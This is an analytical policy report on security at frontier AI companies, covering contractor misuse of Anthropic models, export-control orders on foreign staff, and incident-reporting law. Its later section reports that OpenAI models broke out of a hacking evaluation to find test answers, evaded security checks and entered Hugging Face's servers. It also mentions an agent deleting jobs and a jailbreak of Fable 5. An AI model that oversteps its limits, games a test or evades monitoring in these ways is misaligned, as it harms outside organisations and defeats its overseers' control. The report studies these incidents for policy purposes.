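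### Breaches and complaints

The clearest recent case of unauthorised access happened at Anthropic in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks.

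Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned through an outside tip, as Google had with Ding's earlier uploads. The contractors did not take any weights or reach customers' data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could query the model but not copy it, so the danger was misuse or distillation.

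The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a breach, probably the same incident, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day of its limited release. "Breach" is accurate if it means that people used a model without permission, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that hackers had broken into Anthropic's core systems.

A longer failure involved the same kind of contractor. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for data vendors used Anthropic's models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Only the vendors had vetted these people, so an answer to question 1 that described employee background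 checks would not have covered them.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff also had gaps. An employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive group of computers. Anthropic found out only because one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of other jobs. This gap was in the monitoring of AI agents, not necessarily in the logs of who opens the weights, but it shows why Anthropic made fuller records a goal for January.

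The number of known incidents is a poor way to rank the nine companies. These incidents make Anthropic look careless beside its competitors, but it also publishes more about its failures, and most of the details come from its own risk report. A company that published no such report could have had worse lapses without outsiders knowing.

OpenAI's security record includes the break-in by the Indian security researchers, the recording device found in its office and a 2023 intrusion into its internal messages. Employees have also complained about its security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security could not prevent foreign spies from stealing its weights or methods. He said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led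 to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner's account is consistent with that of the former OpenAI researcher who told Harris and Harris about two unfixed security flaws. They did not name the researcher, so we can't tell how independent the two accounts are. Both describe OpenAI as it was some time ago, and the company says it has since improved.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, close to the estimates from the Financial Times' sources and the head of the SL5 Task Force. These estimates are informed judgements rather than published test results, and they may draw on the same conversations within a small field. But they are consistent with what Anthropic and Google say about their own security.

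### Which of the senators' questions have public answers?

Public information answers question 3 better than it answers the others. Anthropic's answer is a qualified no. Google's standard for its most dangerous models implies the same answer, unless its actual defences are much stronger than the standard requires. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks don't give a clear answer.

Anthropic also partly answers question 2, on weaknesses that companies share, by pointing to uneven security among suppliers and attackers' growing abilities. It partly answers question 9 by calling for outside bodies to hold every leading developer to common standards.

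On question 1, the companies confirm they have some form of screening, monitoring or access control, but do not say how often they check people or what would disqualify someone. Their published security commitments give no figures for PRC nationals (question 5) and list no jobs closed to them (question 6). On questions 7 and 8, OpenAI and xAI promise to report incidents when the law requires it, which leaves open what they would do about a mere suspicion.

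None of the four companies says how many people can access its weights, which the senators asked in question 4. This is the easiest gap to fill, because a company could publish a range, such as 50 to 100 people, without naming anyone or describing any of its defences. Annual updates would show whether the company was reducing access as its models became more valuable.

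## May a company keep Chinese nationals away from its models?

A company usually may not keep people away from its models just because they are Chinese nationals. American law lets an employer exclude people by citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but no general rule requires AI companies to keep PRC nationals away from model weights. This makes question 6 awkward to answer, because a company that listed the jobs it closes to PRC nationals might give the senators evidence of illegal discrimination.

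### How many PRC nationals work at American AI companies?

The senators asked for this number in question 5, but company-level figures are not public, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article on how AI companies could screen foreign staff. The companies themselves might struggle to count. They know the nationality of workers whose visas they sponsor, but permanent residents (green-card holders) don't have to give their country of citizenship on the federal form that every new employee fills in.

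The available estimates cover researchers, not companies' whole workforces. Just Security cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The figure includes people from every country, and many of them may since have become Americans.

The figure usually cited for China is 38%, from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a study of where top AI researchers studied and where they work. Writers disagree about what it measures. Xataka On's *The U.S. Wants to Lead the AI Race at Any Cost* describes it as the share of AI experts in the United States who trained at Chinese universities. Just Security describes it as a share of everyone publishing at leading AI conferences, and Mahmood applies it to top researchers at American companies.

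Xataka On is probably right that the 38% refers to authors working in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that people with first degrees from China made up nearly half of the authors sampled at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. So 38% looks too low for authors worldwide, but it is plausible for those working in the United States, where the share was already 27% in 2019. Mahmood's version is too narrow, because the study covers universities as well as companies.

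Mahmood also infers that these researchers are "likely Chinese nationals". Sheehan, who worked on the original tracker, and Zhuang call a first degree only "a rough proxy" for country of origin. It wrongly includes a Malaysian who studied in Beijing and leaves out a PRC national who took a first degree at Berkeley. Origin is also a poor guide to citizenship, because China does not recognise dual nationality and a researcher who becomes an American citizen stops being a PRC national. If a third of the 38% had become American citizens, the share would fall to about 25%.

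The senators cannot learn from any of this who can reach a model's weights. Many people who run a company's computers never publish at a conference, and many conference authors work at universities.

### The case for keeping PRC nationals out

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Mahmood concludes that Chinese researchers at American companies have little choice but to comply with Beijing's demands. On this view, an employee's character hardly matters, because even an honest engineer could receive an order that is hard to refuse.

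Article 7 is the best argument for sorting people by citizenship, since the duty applies to citizens. But China can't enforce it in California. It needs some other hold over the person, such as property in China, a planned trip home or, as the Gladstone report describes, threats to relatives. China can also put such pressure on some American citizens, and some PRC nationals have no ties that it could exploit.

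Supporters of a ban reply that employers can't reliably tell who is exposed. Several Republican senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, made this argument when they urged the Energy Secretary to bar all Chinese citizens from the US national laboratories, some of which do nuclear research. According to the Indian news site New Kerala, the senators said that the Energy Department couldn't vet so many applicants and that China increasingly hides people's ties to the Communist Party.

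About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. The senators' point about numbers is reasonable for the laboratories, but much weaker for an AI company that has limited access to its weights to 50 people, because the company could investigate each of them thoroughly.

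### The China Initiative and guilt by origin

The main objection to a ban is that it treats people as suspects because of where they come from. John C. Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, raised this objection with a House committee in June. In *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026), he accepts that Chinese economic espionage is a real threat and that Congress has a duty to address it, but argues that investigators have too often treated ancestry as evidence.

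His chief example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. In 2020, a senior official told US attorneys in all 94 districts to bring such cases. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the programme's cases and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law prosecutors used against Linwei Ding.

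An analysis of the department's press releases found that almost 90% of the defendants were of Asian descent. That doesn't prove bias, because a programme aimed at theft for China would probably find many defendants with Chinese connections. Yang cites stronger evidence from research on the Economic Espionage Act, which found that cases against people of Asian descent were twice as likely to end in acquittal, dropped charges or only probation for a false statement. If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, the rates should have been closer.

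Two older cases show how suspicion of a foreign government can extend to American citizens. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese American nuclear scientist, in December 1999 after investigators suspected him of spying for China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, and the judge apologised to him. In 2014 federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, of taking information from a dam database and lying about a meeting with a former classmate. She had told them she thought she last saw him in 2011, when it was 2012. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but the Commerce Department still moved to fire her.

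Lee and Chen were both American citizens, so neither would appear in a company's answer to question 5. A company that adopted a rule about PRC nationals would have to stop managers from quietly extending it to colleagues with Chinese names.

Asian American groups have campaigned to prevent the programme's return. In July 2025, Stop AAPI Hate (2025) published a coalition letter against reinstating it, with signatories including the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Federation of Teachers. In September, 82 organisations objected to a House committee report that directed the Justice Department to effectively revive the programme, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocate Organizations* (2025).

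A defender of restrictions could fairly reply that barring someone from one job is far less serious than prosecuting them, and that the theft at Google did happen. But losing access could end the career of a researcher whose field requires direct work with model weights, and the company would be denying that access without any evidence against the person.

### Would a ban drive talent to China?

Universities including MIT, Stanford and Yale warned during the China Initiative that the climate was pushing researchers to leave. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

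Most top AI researchers who had come from Chinese universities stayed in the United States anyway. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 people with undergraduate degrees from China who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them at companies. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

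The United States may be having more trouble attracting newcomers. Between 2019 and 2022, American institutions' share of top authors at the conference fell from 59% to 42%, while Chinese institutions' share rose from 11% to 28%. Suspicion in America is one possible reason, and another is that Chinese companies began to offer work at the forefront of AI.

The 87% figure doesn't show that a ban would be harmless, since these researchers faced visa delays and suspicion but no general bar from the best jobs. Even a few departures can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, founded Moonshot AI, one of the companies Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude. A ban meant to keep research methods from China could send some of the people who know them there. Beijing seems to value such people, since Mahmood reports that it made researchers at DeepSeek hand in their passports.

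A ban on PRC nationals would also leave China free to recruit a company's other employees. In 2019 courts sentenced two Americans, former CIA officer Kevin Mallory and former Defense Intelligence Agency officer Ron Rockwell Hansen, to twenty and ten years in prison for passing or trying to pass secrets to China. A ban would make recruitment harder for Chinese intelligence, but a company that relaxed its other checks as a result could end up less secure.

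### What the law says

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hiring, firing and work assignments based on national origin, which is roughly the country a person or their ancestors came from. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that preferring American citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination, but that an employer can't accept foreigners of one ancestry and refuse those of another. A company that hires Canadians and Indians to handle model weights but turns away PRC nationals therefore runs a greater legal risk under Title VII than one that hires only American citizens.

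A company that hires only Americans violates a different ban, the Immigration and Nationality Act's prohibition on discrimination by citizenship status in hiring, firing and recruitment. The ban protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently got green cards, but not workers on temporary visas.

Each ban has an exception for requirements that come from the government, so a company's own fear of espionage isn't enough for either. Title VII lets an employer refuse someone who doesn't meet a national security requirement that the government has imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. An employer can discriminate by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

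Export law is the most likely source of a requirement to keep Chinese nationals away from a company's models. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This "deemed export" may need a licence from the Commerce Department. Green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons under the rule.

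Employers that read the export rules too broadly can be sued. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum, wrongly claiming that export law let it hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the claim.

The government does not currently enforce controls on model weights. The Biden administration added the most advanced weights to the list of controlled technology in January 2025, but that May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Just Security points out that a model's answers can still contain controlled information. An employee might receive such information while testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon.

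When a PRC national does need a licence, the company must apply for that person individually and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. Some exceptions spare nationals of partner countries, but none covers China. For military technology, which falls under separate rules, American policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

### A worked case

Suppose an engineer who is a Chinese citizen with a green card applies for a job managing an AI company's model weights. The company rejects her because it bars Chinese nationals from that job.

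A company that refuses to consider a Chinese applicant with a green card can't justify this by the deemed-export rule, because it could show her even controlled technology without a licence. The discrimination bans do protect her. She would have a strong claim of national-origin discrimination, since the company singled out one country. She could also claim discrimination by citizenship status, because the company would have considered her if she had become a US citizen. The company might defeat one of these claims, but it would have trouble defending the policy against both.

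| If the facts were different | What would change |
|---|---|
| She has a work visa instead of a green card | She loses the protection against citizenship-status discrimination, and the company needs a licence if the weights are controlled. Title VII still protects her. |
| She has a green card but let more than six months pass after she could first apply for citizenship | She loses the same protection, but is still not a foreign person under export law. |
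| A government contract requires American citizens for the job | The company can refuse her for that job. |
| She already works there and wants a transfer | Title VII still applies, but the citizenship-status ban covers only hiring, firing and recruitment. |
| The company rejects her after a risk review that it gives every applicant | Its position is much stronger, unless the review is really a test for Chinese origin. |

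Because of the six-month limit, a Chinese citizen who has lived in California as a permanent resident for twenty years may have less protection than one who got a green card last year. Many have an ordinary reason to delay applying for U.S. citizenship, since becoming a U.S. citizen means giving up Chinese citizenship.

### Checking individuals instead

Just Security recommends that companies match their checks to the harm a person could do. For most employees, a company would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny.

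AI companies could borrow a test from American rules on military exports. For certain transfers, the test is whether an employee travels regularly to particular countries, has continuing contact with their officials or citizens, or has business ties there. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone. Such a test could catch an American with a hidden Chinese business partner, whom a nationality rule would miss.

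But such a review would still affect Chinese people most, because they are more likely to visit family in China. If the company treated every phone call home as a warning sign, it would in effect bring back the ban. It would do better to ask about concealment and dependence, such as an undeclared payment or a relative whose job the Chinese state could take away.

Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the scope of the investigation, get written permission and let the applicant request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. The rule also lets innocent people correct mistakes, such as the false suspicion of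 spying that Sherry Chen faced.

A presidential memorandum from early June 2026 may help. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, including help with vetting staff. The government could then keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, though a rejected employee would find that recommendation even harder to challenge.

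### The order of June 2026

For eighteen days, starting a week after that memorandum, the Commerce Department barred nearly all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two of the company's models.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

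The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. It later reported that much weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws.

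On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before exporting the two models or giving any foreign person access to them, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the directive as a ban on "any foreign national". That slightly overstates it, because the legal definition of a foreign person excludes green-card holders. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

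Outsiders also could not tell which of Anthropic's staff the order covered. LBC named three prominent employees born outside the United States, including co-founder Chris Olah, and reported that Reuters could not determine their citizenship.

No known spying by staff prompted the order. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The jailbreak had raised this worry, which was about who might get hold of the models' hacking abilities. Barring Anthropic's foreign engineers did nothing to fix the jailbreak. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a ban could shut out some of the people needed to fix problems like this.

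Other companies worried that they would be next. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government that it needed to hire the best people from anywhere to stay ahead (The State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order probably ended too soon to test that prediction.

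On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and had promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing.

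### Was the order legal?

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The other lets the department tell a company it needs a licence for a particular export because a foreign military intelligence service might obtain the item. That power is tied to a set of countries including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this unprecedented.

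The order's legal basis was weakest for ordinary customers. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or code, and the Commerce Department had long treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe such use as a release of technology. The department could argue that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities from its answers, but it had previously said that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

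The legal case is stronger for employees who handle weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. The department could therefore write a much narrower order that required a licence only for PRC nationals with access to weights. Companies would then have the legal requirement they now lack, and could lawfully keep a PRC national on a work visa away from the weights until they got a licence. The order still wouldn't justify rejecting the engineer with the green card.

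Before June, administration officials suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. The next order could come quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

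On 3 August five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but argued that customers who fear losing an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order, though they didn't show that the order caused the rise.

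The Democrats gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards, its legal powers and how a company could appeal. They asked whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. They also asked how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who "are determined not to present a national security risk", whereas Grassley and Banks had asked companies which jobs they close to PRC nationals.

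## Would the government be told of a theft?

The US government would probably learn of a theft of model weights only if the company chose to report it. None of the five main rules that might apply requires a company to tell a federal security agency. California and New York require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A securities rule can force a company to tell its investors. The clearest duty to report a theft that has caused no known harm is to the European Union.

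| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Does bare theft count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, for models built, offered or running in New York | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief | No |
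| The securities rule on cyber incidents | Companies with publicly traded shares | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Yes, if it would matter to investors |
| The EU's code of practice | Companies that signed it | The EU's AI Office | Five days after learning that their model is involved | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |

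### Theft without injury

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a legal database's copy of the California law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. One is unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, a model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If Chinese intelligence stole a model and quietly used it to search foreign software for flaws, the developer would not have to report the theft. If someone were hurt, the developer would still have to find out that its stolen model was involved before it could report the incident.

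The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, but they need not say if weights are stolen. They also may not make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their published plans, so a company whose weights were stolen might break the law by telling the public that its defences had held.

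New York nearly went further. An earlier version of the RAISE Act listed unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the test as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A company whose dangerous model was stolen would probably have had to report it. But the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word.

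New York kept its reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. But the shorter deadline is of little use against espionage if a theft doesn't have to be reported.

Officials in both states may pass reports to the federal government but don't have to. The public can't request the reports. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

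### Telling investors and Brussels

The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on cyber incidents requires a company to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule covers Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not privately held start-ups.

The theft of its best model's weights would very likely be material to a listed company that mainly sells access to its models. Amazon could more easily argue that the theft of one model would barely affect a company of its size. The same theft might therefore become public at one company and stay secret at another.

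The thief would also learn from a public filing that the company had noticed the theft. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company that wanted a delay would have to approach the Justice Department, which would then know about the theft.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can comply. Reportable incidents include any case in which an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, accesses weights "or associated assets" in secure storage or transfers them out of it. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final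 report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed the code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Meta declined. It must still obey the Act but hasn't accepted the code's five-day deadline. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

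A reluctant company could argue that it has no duty to report a theft, because the AI Act defines serious incidents by harms such as death or damage to property, and its definitions override the code's. That argument would be awkward for a company that had signed the code, which names the exfiltration of weights.

Undisclosed models are a harder case. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the European duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues ask for reports across "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, which should cover a model awaiting its launch. The Next Web may be right about a research model that the company never means to sell.

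President Trump's Executive Order 14409 involves the American agencies best placed to respond to a theft, but it does not require anyone to tell them about one. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Even this voluntary step would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own use, because there would be no release to trigger it.

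### A suspected theft, day by day

Suppose a listed company that has signed the EU code is using an undisclosed model, trained with enough computing power to fall under both state laws. On Monday 1 February 2027, its logs show that a contractor's account opened the files holding the weights and that a large amount of data left the network that night. The contractor denies copying anything, and the company can't prove otherwise.

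If the suspicion is reasonable, the company has until Saturday 6 February to report to the AI Office under the safest reading of the EU code. The company could find reasons to wait. The contractor may not be an "unauthorised actor", because they had permission to open the files. The model also isn't on the market, and the code's wording about suspicion concerns the model's part in a breach, not whether a breach happened.

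The time limit for a securities filing hasn't started, because the company hasn't decided that the incident is material. If it decides that on Tuesday 16 February, it must file by Monday 22 February. California and New York don't require a report, because nobody has been hurt.

In the spring, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The company learns on 1 June that its model was responsible. It has until 4 June to tell New York, 11 June to tell the AI Office about the death and 16 June to tell California. If it believes more deaths are imminent, both states give it 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

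So for four months, the company could obey every American rule while telling officials no more than it told its shareholders. A private company outside the EU code could have told nobody. But the FBI could do most in the first days. Agents searched Linwei Ding's home the day before his flight to Beijing, and would have missed him if Google had alerted the FBI two weeks later.

### What do the companies promise voluntarily?

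In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in its comparison *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Five months later, the senators asked about notification policies in question 7.

Two of them had made narrower promises. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed protections stronger than its second level, ASL-2. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Both promises concern how dangerous a model is, so neither clearly covers a theft. Google could decide that a stolen model meets its test, but it would be judging its own failure.

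Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers unauthorised access to models, so it is relevant to question 2, on weaknesses that companies share. But it commits the companies to telling one another, not the government.

OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident plans and could quickly withdraw a faulty model worldwide. In the answer quoted in the comparison, it did not mention notifying officials. Z.ai, one of the Chinese developers that American agencies have accused of distillation, said it had contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for reaching them.

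The law requires so little reporting of a theft alone that OpenAI's and xAI's later promises to report what it requires add almost nothing. Banks had raised the underlying weakness in May, when he asked what would happen if a company withheld information for financial or political reasons (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026).

### The breach OpenAI did not report

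In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the FBI or the public.

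OpenAI's executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The second reason shows a weakness in question 7, which covers theft by "a PRC or foreign-linked actor". A company that has decided the hacker was acting alone can answer that its policy doesn't apply. But a company is badly placed to judge this, because intelligence services hide behind criminals and false identities, and the FBI can compare an intrusion with others that the company knows nothing about. OpenAI may have been right about this hacker, but by not reporting the breach it gave up a good way to find out.

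The state laws would still not require a report today, because they cover model weights and the hacker took information about methods. The EU code might require one, if "associated assets" includes design details. The securities rule would apply only to a listed company that considered the loss material.

### When the intruder is the company's own model

Within three months of the senators' letters, OpenAI had an incident of the kind covered by question 8, which concerns models that act against their operators' intent. In July 2026, its models broke out of an internal test of their hacking abilities and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

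OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

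Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. It notified Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts that as ten days after the weekend of the hack.

OpenAI therefore acted quickly once it knew, but it found out late, even though some of its staff had seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed models reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier activity was.

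In its first statement and its July updates, OpenAI (2026) said it had contacted Hugging Face, the owners of other affected services and a software supplier. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It did not mention telling a government agency, though it may have done so privately.

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had inadvertently accessed the systems of three outside organisations. One of the three models involved was an internal research model, according to Senator Jim Banks's office. Neither company's incident is known to have involved China or the theft of weights, so a notification policy written only for espionage would not have covered either.

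It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its incident to California. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but exempts evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. This evaluation tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. An independent review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that the models had evaded automated security checks at both companies, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its deadline was 4 August. Outsiders can't check whether it filed a report because such reports are confidential.

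Most of the official questions came after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. Fifteen state attorneys general asked the company for more information, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. On 10 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to safety information (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)).

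### What is a duty to notify worth when the company doesn't know?

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company more time the less closely it watches its systems. The EU code's five-day deadline runs from awareness, so OpenAI had until 25 July. If it had run from the intrusion on 11 July, it would have ended on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. In Ding's case, even a one-hour reporting period would have started about 19 months after his first uploads.

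If companies notice one theft in five and report half of those, the government learns of 10% of thefts. A reporting law that every company obeyed would double that to 20%. If companies instead noticed three thefts in five and still reported half, the government would learn of 30%. In this example, better detection reveals more thefts to the government than full compliance does, though a good law could encourage both.

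New York's wording is better than California's here because its deadline can start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. That gives managers a reason to get worrying alerts to someone who understands them. OpenAI's warning signs in May and June might have tested this rule if the law had been in force and covered the behaviour.

Outsiders can also expose some incidents. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and outside tips exposed both Ding's earlier uploads and the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports and to make it easy for others to report them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked AI agents to do and what the agents did.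 These records could help a victim identify the responsible company sooner, but the company would have to remove security secrets from them first.

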